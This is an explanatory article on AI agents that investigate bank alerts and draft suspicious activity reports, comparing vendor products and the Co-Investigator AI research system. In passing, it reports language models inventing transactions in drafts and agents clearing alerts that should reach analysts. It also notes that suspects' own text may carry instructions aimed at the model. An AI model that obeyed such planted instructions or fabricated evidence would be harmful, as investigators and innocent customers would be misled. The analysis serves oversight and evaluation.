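# AI agents that investigate alerts and draft suspicious activity reports in banks

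## From alert to report: what banks must do and what an agent takes over

Banks in most countries must tell the authorities when they suspect that money passing through their accounts comes from crime. The laws and bank procedures for doing this are usually called anti-money-laundering (AML). In the United States, the main AML law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA), under which banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs). Some other countries call these suspicious transaction reports. A SAR is a confidential form with a free-text section, called the narrative, where the bank explains who did what and why it looks wrong. Banks send SARs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that writes the reporting rules and gives law enforcement access to the reports.

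Each SAR takes many steps of clerical and investigative work. Banks now give some of these steps to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out several actions, such as querying databases, towards a goal.

The volumes explain much of the appeal. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the year's SARs at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. That total includes casinos, money transmitters, brokers and other filers. For banks, savings associations and credit unions alone, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives about 2.19 million in calendar 2025, a little over half of the 4.1 million it counts for all filers. (The two totals cover different twelve-month periods and don't match, so the bank figure belongs with the 4.1 million.)

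A few very large institutions file a large share of these reports. The top ten filers accounted for about 45% of the fiscal 2024 total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so a software change at a few firms can alter much of what the police receive. But most filers rarely send a SAR. Of the institutions that filed any in 2019, 56% sent fewer than ten that year, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020).

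### One case, start to finish

In an invented example, a 20-year-old student opens a bank account and tells the bank to expect wages from a café job and an allowance from her parents. For a year, those are the deposits she receives. Then, over three weeks in February, 41 people with no visible connection to her send her between $150 and $400 each, $11,600 in total. She wires $11,000 of it to an account abroad in four payments, each within two days of receiving the money.

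Compliance staff would recognise a typology here, a known pattern of financial crime. In this one, known as the money mule, a criminal recruits someone with a clean account, often a young person, to pass on stolen money for a small cut. But the customer might have an innocent reason for the payments, such as collecting money for a group trip and paying a hostel in Lisbon.

On March 2 the bank's monitoring software produces an alert, a notice that the account matches a rule or scores as unusual. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, also lists referrals from employees and inquiries from law enforcement as sources of such notices.

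The alert goes to level-one review, where a reviewer either closes it or escalates it. The reviewer compares the transfers with what the student said about herself, reads the payment messages and checks for earlier alerts. If the messages read "Lisbon trip" and the payee were a hostel, the reviewer would close the alert. Here the messages are blank and the payee is a private person, so the reviewer escalates it.

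A level-two investigator now looks further, reviewing a year of transactions and the login records and searching news and sanctions lists. The investigator also checks who else pays the same foreign account and finds three other student customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information about suspected laundering, so the investigator can contact the senders' banks. FinCEN counted more than 65,000 SARs that referred to such sharing in fiscal 2025. Two of the senders' banks reply that their customers paid for concert tickets that never came.

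Under the FFIEC manual, the bank's task is to describe the suspicious activity as well as it can, and law enforcement is responsible for confirming the underlying crime. The file then goes to the person or committee with authority to decide whether to file a report. At the student's bank, that is the BSA officer, the person a US bank must appoint to run its compliance with the Act. The manual describes the filing decision as "an inherently subjective judgment", so it directs examiners to look mainly at whether the bank has a sound process and follows it.

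Once the BSA officer decides to file, someone drafts the narrative, a supervisor reads it, and the bank submits the form through FinCEN's electronic filing system. The core of the narrative might read: "Between February 9 and March 1 the subject, a student with a stated income of $900 a month, received 41 transfers from unrelated individuals and wired 95% of the funds to one account abroad. Three other student customers sent funds to the same account." A person or an agent had to find the records that support each of these details.

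### What the law requires

The duty itself is short. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the federal regulation, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money;
- the transaction is a way of evading the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements;
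- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has found no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The student's case falls most easily under the third ground. No single transfer to her exceeds $400, but the $5,000 threshold applies to the total. For criminal violations, the bank regulators' parallel rules, set out in the FFIEC manual, add a $25,000 threshold when the bank can't name a suspect and set no minimum when the suspect is a bank insider. A bank may also report smaller amounts voluntarily.

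The phrase "reason to suspect" matters especially when a bank uses agents. On a natural reading, a bank had reason to suspect if it held facts that would raise suspicion, even if it drew no conclusion from them. An agent can collect many facts that no person at the bank ever reads but that are still in the bank's files.

The bank must file within 30 calendar days after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect on the day of detection, it may take another 30 days to identify one, for a maximum of 60. If the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also call law enforcement immediately.

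According to the FFIEC manual, the filing period starts when the bank determines, after an appropriate review, that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert appears. The review should take no longer than is reasonable. If the investigator reviewing the student's account makes that determination on March 20, the report is due by April 19. Using an agent makes the date of determination harder to establish. If the software labels the account suspicious on March 2 but nobody reads the label until March 12, it's unclear which date counts.

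*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent system for drafting SARs, lists the contents of a SAR as the subject's identifying details, the dates and category of the activity, the reporting institution, a contact person and the narrative, with supporting documents that the bank keeps for at least five years. FinCEN's system can't detect a false statement, but it rejects a form if certain critical fields are blank, unless the bank ticks "unknown".

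Most narratives are short, but that doesn't make them easy to get right. By FinCEN's count, about 44% in 2019 ran to half a page or less and another 39% to no more than a page. *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Law360, 2024), by lawyers at Jenner & Block, lists the faults that regulators find: narratives that leave out part of the who, what, when, where and why, reports that omit connected parties, and reports filed late because of backlogs. A report on the student that left out the other three accounts would have the second fault.

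A bank and anyone working for it must also keep a SAR, and any information that would reveal that one exists, secret from the person it concerns. The regulation applies this rule to any "agent" of a bank, meaning a person or firm acting for the bank rather than a software agent. A suspect who learns of a report can empty the account and warn others involved. Banks have often taken the rule as a reason to tell customers as little as possible. In September 2026 the regulators clarified how much a bank may discuss, without changing the law, in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, explain that an account closure may relate to suspected fraud, and teach customers about money mule schemes. The student's bank can therefore ask her what the 41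 transfers were for, but it can't tell her that it has filed a SAR. The secrecy rule also applies when a bank sends case data to an outside company's language model, and the Jenner & Block lawyers advise banks to establish where that data will be stored and who can read it.

The examiners' manual still advises banks to document decisions *not* to file, but guidance from October 2025 overrides it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that banks no longer need to record why they did not file, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. This saves staff work, but it also means that if an agent wrongly closes a case, the law alone doesn't guarantee a written reason to review later. Further changes may follow, since FinCEN (2026) has proposed new rules for banks' overall AML programs.

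### How long it takes

Naik and colleagues open their paper with a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. People arguing for automation often cite this range.

In its 2020 notice, FinCEN divided the work into six stages: running a monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning alerts into cases, reviewing cases, documenting decisions not to file, and filing. It then assigned a number of minutes to each type of report. Both ends of the range are sums of minutes from FinCEN's table, and they cover only the sixth stage, in which the bank drafts, submits and stores the report. Richards (2020), in *Analysis & Commentary*, a blog post for the software vendor Verafin, attributes the range to the last three stages, but the sums include no time for the other two.

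| Type of report | Drafting and submitting (minutes) | Storing (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Reports in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up on continuing activity, sent in a batch (all filers) | 20 | 5 | 25 | 358,736 |
| Ordinary first report by a bank or credit union, sent in a batch | 40 | 5 | 45 | 1,157,995 |
| The same, sent singly | 60 | 15 | 75 | 155,779 |
| Complex first report by a bank or credit union, sent in a batch | 200 | 5 | 205 | 17,516 |
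| The same, sent singly | 300 | 15 | 315 | 8,997 |

Fewer than 1% of first reports from banks and credit unions fell into the 315-minute class, the top of the range, and about 86% fell into the 45-minute one. All of these figures are assumptions that FinCEN based on features such as the length of the narrative and the number of subjects, without anyone timing the work.

FinCEN also gives a broader average of 1.98 hours per SAR, which includes 20 minutes for reviewing each case that might lead to a first report and 25 minutes for documenting each case the institution drops. In a 2018 survey, 13 banks filed on 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. FinCEN applied that rate to filers of all kinds and inferred that they reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 to produce 2.3 million first reports. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024)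 keeps the 1.98-hour average and gives a total of 8.6 million hours of work a year. Documenting decisions not to file accounted for about a quarter of the hours in the 2020 calculation. That task has since become optional, so the average is probably too high now for a bank that has stopped doing it.

Neither number covers the first three stages. FinCEN left them out because it had no adequate data, and Richards thinks they may be the most burdensome part of the process. Many agents work in these stages, reviewing alerts and assembling cases. A vendor may be right that its agent has cut alert review from an hour to five minutes, but there is no official baseline for checking the claim.

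### Four kinds of software

Computers have had a part in this for decades, and the word "AI" covers several quite different tools.

The oldest way to generate alerts is with a rule. Someone at the bank sets a condition, such as more than 20 transfers from new senders in 30 days with over 80% of the money leaving within 48 hours, and the software flags every account that meets it. Anyone can later work out why an account was flagged. But the rule also flags harmless accounts, such as that of a student ski club treasurer who collects and passes on members' trip payments in the same week every winter.

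A scoring model compares an account with its own history or with similar customers and produces a number for how unusual it looks. The examiners' manual calls such systems "intelligent", a label that predates language models. A scoring model may flag a mule who stops at 19 transfers and so does not trigger the rule. But it can be harder to tell why a score is high, and the model does nothing more after raising the alert, so a person still has to find out what happened.

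A language model that writes on request is used at the end of the process, when the investigator pastes in the evidence and gets back a draft narrative. The investigator has chosen what to look up and include, so if they never searched for the other three students, the draft won't mention them. The draft may also contain things that were not in the evidence, as Naik and colleagues found when they tried this method on real case data.

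An agent starts from the alert and a goal, such as establishing whether the transfers have a lawful explanation. It can use the transaction database, customer files, web search and the case system. It makes a plan, runs a query, and uses the result to pick the next one. In the student's case, the first query shows that all four wires went to one foreign account. The agent then searches for other customers who pay that account, finds three, compares their login records with hers and writes up the result. Nobody told it in advance to look for other students. In the design of Naik and colleagues, a planning component chooses which specialist agents to start, depending on the type of crime that an earlier component has detected.

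That freedom is useful, but it also makes an agent harder to check. Two similar alerts may get different inquiries. If the agent stops after one query because it has found a plausible explanation, such as a trip to Lisbon, its write-up can read well even though it skipped a search it needed. A reviewer has to look at the queries as well as the conclusion.

Banks combine these tools. A rule or a score raises the alert, and an agent that uses a language model then takes over. In practice, software counts as an agent if it chooses each step based on the last result, rather than following a sequence that an engineer fixed beforehand. Product names don't reliably show which tools are agents.

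### A scale of delegated steps

A bank's agent may do anything from fetching account statements to sending reports to the Treasury. Dividing the work on a case into six steps, in the order they happen, makes it possible to compare systems.

| Step | In the student's case | If the software gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | Creates a file for the alert and links it to related alerts | The four student accounts stay in four separate files |
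| Gathering evidence | Pulls transactions, logins, customer details and news | A missing or invented fact passes into every later step |
| Closing | Ends the inquiry without a report | The mule account keeps running, and perhaps nobody looks again |
| Escalating | Sends the alert to a level-two investigator | An investigator loses time on a trip to Lisbon |
| Drafting | Writes the narrative | Police read a wrong or incomplete account, unless a reviewer catches it |
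| Filing | Settles that the bank will report, and submits the form | An innocent customer enters the database, or a guilty one stays out of it |

The software's authority doesn't rise evenly down this table. Escalating an alert comes after closing one, but it is much safer to delegate because a person looks at the result as part of their normal work. Someone will find a wrongly closed alert only if they deliberately check closed alerts.

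At each step, the software may either recommend an action, which takes effect only after a named person signs off, or act by itself. An agent that recommends closing the student's alert can run on the same code as one that closes it. They differ in the bank's settings and in how carefully the person reviews the recommendation. Human sign-off is most firmly established at the last step, the decision to file. The Jenner & Block lawyers wrote in 2024 that this decision remained, "for now, at least", with compliance staff and leadership, because regulators expect it to. They also wrote that a bank using a vendor's AI tool stays liable for meeting its own reporting duty.

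## Agents in use at banks: FIS with Anthropic, Nasdaq Verafin and Bretton

Vendors already sell agents for nearly every step before filing, but they differ in which steps they leave to staff. FIS, a large supplier of banking software, sells an agent that gathers evidence and, by FIS's account, leaves every decision to investigators. Bretton AI, a startup formerly named Greenlite, advertises agents that also make decisions and write narratives. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) uses agents from Nasdaq Verafin, a vendor of financial-crime software, mainly on alerts that are related to SAR work but not part of it. The performance claims for all three come from the vendors or their customers.

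### FIS and Anthropic

A bank's core system is the software that holds its accounts and records every payment. FIS supplies such systems to thousands of institutions, so it already holds many of the records investigators need to look up. On May 4, 2026, FIS (2026) announced the Financial Crimes AI Agent, which runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic placed engineers inside FIS to help design the product.

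When a case opens, the FIS agent collects evidence from the bank's core systems, compares the activity with known typologies and presents the highest-risk cases to investigators. FIS's own systems hold records of transactions, payments, deposits, credit and customer activity. The agent connects to core systems from other suppliers through open integration standards.

In the student's case, the investigator would open the file and find the 41 transfers, the four wires and her stated income already there, probably with a note that the pattern fits a money mule. The three other students would appear only if the evidence package includes a search for everyone else who pays the same foreign account. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, says that every conclusion the agent reaches links back to its source data. Such links let an investigator catch an invented transfer in seconds,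 but they don't reveal a search the agent never ran, because that search produced no conclusion to check.

The May announcement is inconsistent about who makes the decisions. FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, says, "Every bank in the world wants AI that acts, not just assists." But Pelosi says that "every decision stays with the investigator", and FIS's description of the product matches Pelosi's account. That puts the agent at the second step of the scale, gathering evidence.

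FIS also says the agent will improve the quality of SAR narratives, which suggests that it drafts or edits them. The company says the agent will reduce false positives, meaning alerts about harmless activity, but an agent that starts when a case opens is too late to prevent the alert. It can help someone close the case sooner, perhaps by presenting the evidence in a way that points to an innocent explanation, which in practice is close to recommending that the case be closed.

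Ranking cases is also a kind of decision. A student with $11,600 looks minor next to a company that has moved $4 million through shell firms, so her case might wait at the bottom of the list for weeks. Nobody has closed it, but the foreign account keeps receiving money in the meantime.

When FIS announced the agent, two banks were in development with it: BMO, one of Canada's largest banks, and Amalgamated Bank, a much smaller one based in New York. FIS planned to offer it to its other clients in the second half of 2026. On October 16, Targeted News Service carried an FIS release announcing that its "AML Investigations Agent" was commercially available. This is almost certainly the same product under a new name, since FIS describes each as the first in its planned series of agents and credits Anthropic's help with both. FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes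 soar* (2026) reports that the agent is now open to all US banks, including those that are not FIS clients. Its availability does not establish that any bank is running it on live cases.

For a bank that is new to FIS, buying the agent also changes where its case data goes. FIS says that client data stays within infrastructure it controls, as does the governance and auditing layer, even when the source data is stored elsewhere. So FIS would hold the log of what the agent did, although it doesn't otherwise hold the bank's accounts. Before the agent works on its first case, the bank would want to know how an examiner can get that log.

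### First National Bank of Omaha

FNBO, a bank with $34.6 billion in assets, has agents in live use. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* names two, the Agentic Sanctions Analyst and the Agentic EDD Analyst.

The first handles sanctions alerts. Screening software raises one when the name of a customer or payee resembles a name on a government list of people and companies that banks may not deal with. Most matches are coincidences. If a customer wires money to an Ivan Petrov in Sofia, and the list has an Ivan Petrov too, the reviewer compares birth dates, addresses and other details to see whether they are the same man. If they are, the bank has to stop the payment and report it to the Treasury's sanctions office, even if the money is not from crime.

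EDD stands for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. For a shop that sends money abroad for migrant workers, a reviewer would look at who owns the business, where its cash comes from and whether the account's activity still fits what the owner told the bank. This work produces an updated view of the customer.

Neither task involves drafting a SAR. An EDD review may turn up something that leads to a SAR, such as $90,000 in cash that the shop's owner can't explain, but someone then has to investigate the money and write the report. Nasdaq Verafin's figure for time saved on EDD alerts doesn't include that work.

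One reason to use the agents, according to David Dawson, FNBO's BSA officer, is that investigators who gather information by hand from several systems begin from "variable starting points", which makes them less effective. Two people with the same alert may open different databases and so reason from different facts. An agent that assembles the same package each time removes that variation, but it can also leave the same information out of every package. If nobody has connected the agent to the login records, every investigator at the bank starts without them, and comparing files would not reveal the omission.

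Dawson describes the agents as gathering evidence. In its account of FNBO, Nasdaq Verafin does not say whether either agent may close an alert by itself, or who signs off if it does. This matters a great deal for sanctions alerts because the money leaves once a reviewer or an agent clears a sanctioned payee, whereas a money mule whose alert the bank wrongly closes may trigger another one the next month.

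FNBO cut the time it spends on EDD and sanctions alerts by 50%, according to Nasdaq Verafin. The overall time saved depends on how much of the team's work these alerts took up. If ten investigators spent 40% of their time on them, the cut would free 20% of the team's hours, equivalent to two full-time people. Nasdaq Verafin also says the agents let the bank redirect "up to 50%" more investigator capacity to broader analysis. If that means half of the whole team's time, halving the time spent on these alerts would free that much only if the investigators had been working on nothing else.

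*How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, reports a wider version of the claim. In it, the bank says that agents halve the time needed to *research* fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. Money-laundering alerts can lead to SARs, so this brings FNBO's agents closer to the student's case. But research is only one part of handling an alert. If an alert takes 40 minutes, with 30 spent on research and 10 on deciding and writing a note, halving the research time cuts the total to 25 minutes, a saving of about 38%. Even this wider claim covers only investigating alerts, and the drafting of reports is still to come.

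### Bretton

Bretton AI offers to automate more than the other two. Its main product page, *AI agents for financial crime compliance*, advertises "Full L1 & L2 Automation". Bretton uses L1 to mean data gathering and analysis, and L2 to mean "decisioning" and writing narratives. So the company is offering to automate the decision to close or escalate as well as the work that leads up to it, although the page also says that agents draft a full report "for review", which implies a human reader.

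*The Bretton Ledger*, Bretton AI's public product changelog, gives a much better idea of how the agents run. It is also more candid than most marketing, because the company explains each change by describing what was wrong before.

Suppose the student's bank used Bretton. When her alert appears in the bank's case management tool, a workflow imports it and builds a case. An agent reviews her transactions, does web research and applies the written policies the bank has uploaded. It produces findings, a narrative and an outcome. The outcome determines which agent runs next, if any, and the second agent receives everything the first one produced. At the end of a step, the software can write the result, such as a case note or a decision to close, back into the bank's tool.

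Bretton says this lets a workflow run from incoming alert to recorded outcome "without manual handoffs", meaning that staff no longer have to create cases, upload documents and copy results across by hand. A bank can still require a person to approve an outcome before it takes effect. But copying results by hand required somebody to at least open the case, so a bank that automates this step has to add a separate check if it wants one.

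Linking agents also lets one agent's errors pass to the next. If the first agent wrongly concludes that the 41 transfers were contributions to a group trip, the second starts with that finding and a narrative supporting it. The second agent may check the explanation against the records again or just build on it.

Bretton offers a separate workspace, Workbench, for investigations led by a person. The analyst can ask questions about a case, attach documents and edit the narrative. Workbench can explain why an agent reported what it did, and it checks recalculated figures against the raw case data. On the student's file, an analyst could have it confirm that $11,000 out of $11,600 is 95%, then ask who else pays the foreign account. Workbench is more modest than "full automation" because the analyst chooses the questions. A bank could well use agents for level-one reviews and have staff handle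 level-two investigations with Workbench, regardless of the automation advertised on the product page.

Narratives in Workbench carry citations as clickable footnotes. Analysts can hide the footnotes when they export the text to another system, an option Bretton added because some teams wanted clean text. A supervisor who reads a sentence about three other student customers in the version without footnotes has to go back into Bretton to find the records behind it.

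### What Bretton lets its agents close

At least some of Bretton's software closes alerts by itself. In a changelog entry on screening alerts, the kind that name matching produces, Bretton writes that "every alert that is cleared when it should reach an analyst adds risk" and that an upgrade has resulted in "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically".

"Fewer" implies that the earlier version cleared some alerts that an analyst should have seen, and the new version may still do so. Bretton gives no count or rate, so the error rate could be one alert in fifty or one in a hundred thousand. The entry concerns name matches, so it doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly close a transaction alert like the student's. Bretton has also published a benchmark, L1 AML Bench, of how often models handle such alerts correctly. Still, vendors rarely disclose this type of error in writing,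 and a bank should prefer that they do.

According to the same entry, the upgrade applies to every screening alert, and customers don't have to turn anything on. So a bank that had tested the old version was now running a different one. The new version is presumably better, but a bank can only know that about its own alerts if it reruns some old ones, especially those its analysts had escalated, and compares the results.

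Updates can also change how much the agents decide. Bretton's payment screening software used to mark every match on a Chinese name as needing investigation, and a person looked at each one. Bretton then improved how the software matches Chinese names, and it lists the benefit as "higher automation and less manual review". This may be an improvement, since reviewing every match manually delays many innocent people's payments. It also lets the software close a class of alerts that used to reach a person, because the matching method improved rather than because the bank decided to delegate more.

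Bretton gives banks several tools for checking the agents' work. An audit log lists, in order, each agent's actions and the evidence behind a result. On screening alerts, a confidence band shows how strongly the evidence supports the outcome, so reviewers can focus on outcomes with weaker support. Administrators can set how often each type of outcome is sampled for review. For example, a bank might re-examine 20% of closed alerts but only 2% of escalated ones, because an investigator will see those anyway.

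Software has a part in the checking too. When a quality reviewer opens a sampled case, Bretton's system has already filled in the scorecard, with a list of specific problems, each backed by a quote from the case. The reviewer then accepts or changes the answers. This will probably speed things up and catch errors that a tired person would skip. It also means that one vendor's software has both produced the work and written the first draft of its inspection, and the two could share a blind spot. (Whether human reviewers catch what such drafts leave out is a separate question, and sampling has limits of its own.)

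Bretton also sells a managed service, in which its own engineers and industry specialists build, tune and operate a compliance program for the customer. The service includes human oversight, so the people reviewing the agents' work may not be bank employees. This could be the only affordable way for a small bank that files five SARs a year to get experienced reviewers, but the bank should find out whose name goes on a closed alert.

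Bretton says that institutions under the three main federal bank regulators trust its product. This claim doesn't show which steps a given bank has handed over to agents. It would cover both a customer that lets agents clear screening alerts unattended and one that makes an analyst approve each result.

### The products on the scale

| | FIS | Verafin at FNBO | Bretton |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the agent | A case opens | A sanctions or EDD alert | An alert, an upload or another agent's result |
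| Opening a case | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Gathering evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closing | Investigator decides | Not stated | Clears some screening alerts by itself |
| Escalating | Ranks cases; investigator decides | Not stated | An outcome can start the next agent |
| Drafting a SAR | Promises better narratives | Not part of the sanctions or EDD work | Writes narratives for review |
| Filing | Investigator decides | Not part of the sanctions or EDD work | Not advertised |
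| Status in late 2026 | On sale to all US banks | Live | On sale, with customers |

The agents are most alike in how they gather evidence. FIS says investigators lose most of their time at this step, assembling records from disconnected systems. The products differ most at the closing step, and an evaluation based only on speed would show little of that difference.

### What the time savings measure

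The headline claim in FIS's announcement is that investigations will shrink "from hours to minutes", but its list of key facts gives "days to minutes". These could both be true of the same case if the first measures working time and the second measures total time. An investigation that takes three days from start to finish may involve only two hours of work, with the rest spent waiting for a colleague or for access to a system. A bank should ask FIS for the two savings separately, because reducing the work lowers costs, while reducing the wait gets reports out sooner.

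The time people need to make decisions also limits how much faster an investigation can get. If an investigation takes four hours and three of them go on gathering evidence, an agent that does all the gathering instantly still leaves an hour of reading, thinking and writing. For the agent to cut the total to 15 minutes this way, gathering would have to take up 94% of the original time, and FIS claims only that it takes up "the majority". So if a bank does report 15-minute investigations, either gathering was an unusually large share of the work or the investigators are spending less time on judgment than before. Less time on judgment might be fine if better-organised evidence is quicker to read, but it might also mean that investigators have started to accept the agent's findings without checking them.

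A bigger gap is in measuring missed crime. FIS says it will evaluate its agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and case review time, and FNBO's 50% is also a measure of time. These measures improve when an agent helps someone close a case that should have led to a SAR, because closing the case takes less time and money.

In an invented example, a bank gets 10,000 alerts a year, of which 300 deserve a SAR. Staff spend half an hour on the first review of each alert, and another four hours investigating and writing the report for each one that deserves a SAR. The bank installs an agent that halves the time for first reviews, which saves 2,500 hours. But the agent also tends to accept innocent explanations too easily, so staff close 60 of the 300 alerts instead of pursuing them, which saves another 240 hours. Managers see 2,740 hours saved and a lower cost per case, while the bank files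 a fifth fewer reports. They might take that drop as a sign that the agent has removed false positives.

A bank can test for this before the agent goes live by running it on old alerts with the outcomes hidden and counting how many of the cases that led to SARs the agent would have closed. The test is useful, but it measures agreement with the bank's past investigators, not whether they were right. If they never noticed a certain type of laundering, the test set has no correctly labelled examples of it, and an agent that also misses it won't lose points.

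Agents could well make banks miss less suspicious activity. An investigator with 30 files to review may well skip the search for other customers who pay the student's foreign account, while an agent can easily run it on every file. Shorter reviews would also reduce the backlogs that make banks file late. If FNBO uses the hours it has saved for broader analysis, its staff may find schemes that no single alert would reveal. To show this, the bank would have to count the schemes they find in those hours and compare the total with what they found before.

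## Co-Investigator AI and the drafting of the report

Naik and colleagues explain how their drafting system, Co-Investigator AI, works, whereas vendors mostly describe their software by its results. The system passes the data behind an alert through a series of agents and checks to produce a draft narrative, which an investigator then edits. On the scale of delegated steps, the system gathers evidence and drafts, and people still make the decisions.

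### Why one prompt was not enough

Naik and colleagues first gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 the case data in a single prompt and asked for a narrative. On simple cases that followed a standard pattern, the models wrote coherent drafts in the expected format. The results got much worse when a case had several subjects, more than one type of crime or a long transaction history. The models then made up transactions, interactions and notes, despite instructions not to add anything.

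The student's case becomes one of these harder cases once the investigator finds the three other students who pay the same foreign account. A model tracking four sets of deposits could attribute one student's payment to another student. It could also write that the first student "told the bank" the money was for a trip, even though nobody had asked her.

Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the drafting had saved. To be sure that nothing in a narrative is invented, an investigator has to find the source of every statement, which is much of the work of writing one by hand. The paper doesn't report how many cases the researchers tried or how often the drafts contained invented statements. The rates above 20–30% that it mentions come from other people's work.

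Their solution was to split the job among components that each do one thing and leave a result for another component to check.

### From the alert to a draft

First, ordinary data-processing software turns the alert, the transactions and the account details into a structured summary, such as 41 deposits totaling $11,600 and four wires abroad. The later agents work from this summary, so if it records a $250 deposit as $2,500, the draft will probably repeat the mistake.

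A masking layer then replaces names, account numbers and other confidential details with placeholders before the data goes to an outside company's language model. The layer combines RoBERTa, a language model used here to label words rather than write text, with a conditional random field, a statistical method that chooses the labels for a whole sequence of words together. This helps it recognise names in the middle of a message, where no column heading identifies them. The placeholders must also be consistent across records. If the foreign account became "Account 7" in the student's records and "Account 12" in another customer's, the agents couldn't detect that both had paid the same person. Naik and colleagues describe the masking as highly precise but publish no error rate, and any name the layer misses goes to the outside company.

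Next, the system estimates which typologies, or types of crime, fit the case. Tools scan the records for risk indicators, such as unusual logins or out-of-character payments. Classifiers then make the estimate from these indicators and past data. They combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether most of the money left within 48 hours. In a random forest, the trees produce separate results, which are then pooled. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

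The result is a ranked list with a confidence score for each typology, for example 0.8 for a money mule and 0.3 for identity theft. The scores needn't add up to one, because a case can involve several crimes. The classifiers don't write text, so they can't invent a transaction. But the planning agent uses the ranking, the other agents' findings and the investigator's requests to decide which specialist agents to start, so a wrong ranking can misdirect the rest of the inquiry.

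Seven specialists, which the paper calls typology agents, look at transaction fraud, the volume and speed of payments, country risk, the text of messages, unusual locations, the state of the account, and payment disputes. For the student, the planning agent would probably start the ones for payment speed, country risk and the state of the account. The payment speed agent would report that 95% of the money left within days. The account agent might point out that the account had behaved normally for a year, which could mean that someone else now controls it. Agents like these also read text written by the people under investigation, and Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, warns that it can contain instructions aimed at the model.

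A separate tool looks for hidden links between accounts, which is how the system would find the three other students. Another agent searches outside sources such as news and sanctions lists. It connects to them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents discover and call available tools. For the student's case, it might search for news about the person who received the wires. This search needs the person's real name, which the masking layer hides from outside language models, and the paper doesn't explain how the search would work despite the masking. If the name is common, the search could also return an arrest report about someone else.

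The narrative agent combines all of this into a draft. It uses a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write intermediate steps before the final text. It also attaches confidence scores to parts of the narrative to show how strong the evidence is. The masking layer restores the real names so that the investigator can compare the draft with the file.

### The validating agent and the investigator

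A validating agent checks the draft before the investigator starts work on it. The agent uses a language model to judge whether the narrative is coherent, and fixed rules to find mismatches with the typology agents' findings, including findings the draft left out. It also compares amounts, dates, countries and identities with the structured summary from the first step, and checks that the draft contains what the regulations require. It passes any problems to the investigator for review.

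These checks aren't equally reliable. If the draft lists a $10,000 wire from the student and the summary lists it as $11,000, a rule will always catch the mismatch. It won't catch the $250 deposit that the first step recorded as $2,500, because the draft and the summary both have the wrong amount. A full check would have to compare the draft with the bank's original records.

The language model's judgement is weaker. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a generated text against structured data, in this case on credit card portfolios. When GPT-4o compared texts in the study, it preferred ones with no grounding in the data to ones that had passed the checks. It also chose whichever text was in slot A 83% of the time, so the order seems to have mattered more than the content. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may judge better. But an ungrounded text has an advantage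 with any judge that scores how well it reads, because its writer can include whatever reads best, whether or not the data support it.

The investigator then corrects the draft in a secure editor. Naik and colleagues intend the draft as a starting point and reject what they call an "approve-and-go" approach, although reviewers can miss errors too. A feedback agent records the edits and uses them in later drafts. The system also keeps a memory of regulations, past narratives and patterns from earlier cases. This should make reports more consistent, but it can also preserve bad habits. If the bank's old narratives rarely mention connected accounts, the new ones may omit them too.

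*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, by Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), describes a prototype that gives people a smaller role. The researchers built it with a Danish startup that was applying for a crypto licence, and tested it on 816,227 trades in gaming-related digital collectibles. In a sample case, two wallets repeatedly trade with each other at about $60 to $65 a time, and the prototype's output ends with the statement that a suspicious transaction report is "ready for submission". The researchers estimate that the prototype handles triage, case assembly and drafting in under a minute, and that this could cut the time per report by more than 98% from FinCEN's average of 1.98 hours. That would leave less than two and a half minutes per report for the software and the human reviewer together. The researchers evaluated the prototype through walkthroughs and reviews with compliance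 staff, and did not measure its accuracy.

### What the six investigators rated

Naik and colleagues asked six investigators at a global fintech company to rate Co-Investigator AI's drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.52 for how completely the drafts covered the contents of a SAR and 3.06 for the time they would save. They divided these means by five and concluded that the drafts are 70% complete on average and save investigators around 61% of their time.

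Both percentages are average ratings divided by five, not measurements of completeness or time saved. Nobody counted the elements missing from the drafts or timed investigators working with and without a draft. A 3 for time saved means the rater found the draft moderately helpful, which could mean it saved 10% of the time or 60%. Dividing by five also makes low ratings look better than they are, because a draft that everyone gave the lowest rating would still score 20%. If the lowest rating counted as zero, 3.52 would become 63% and 3.06 would become 52%.

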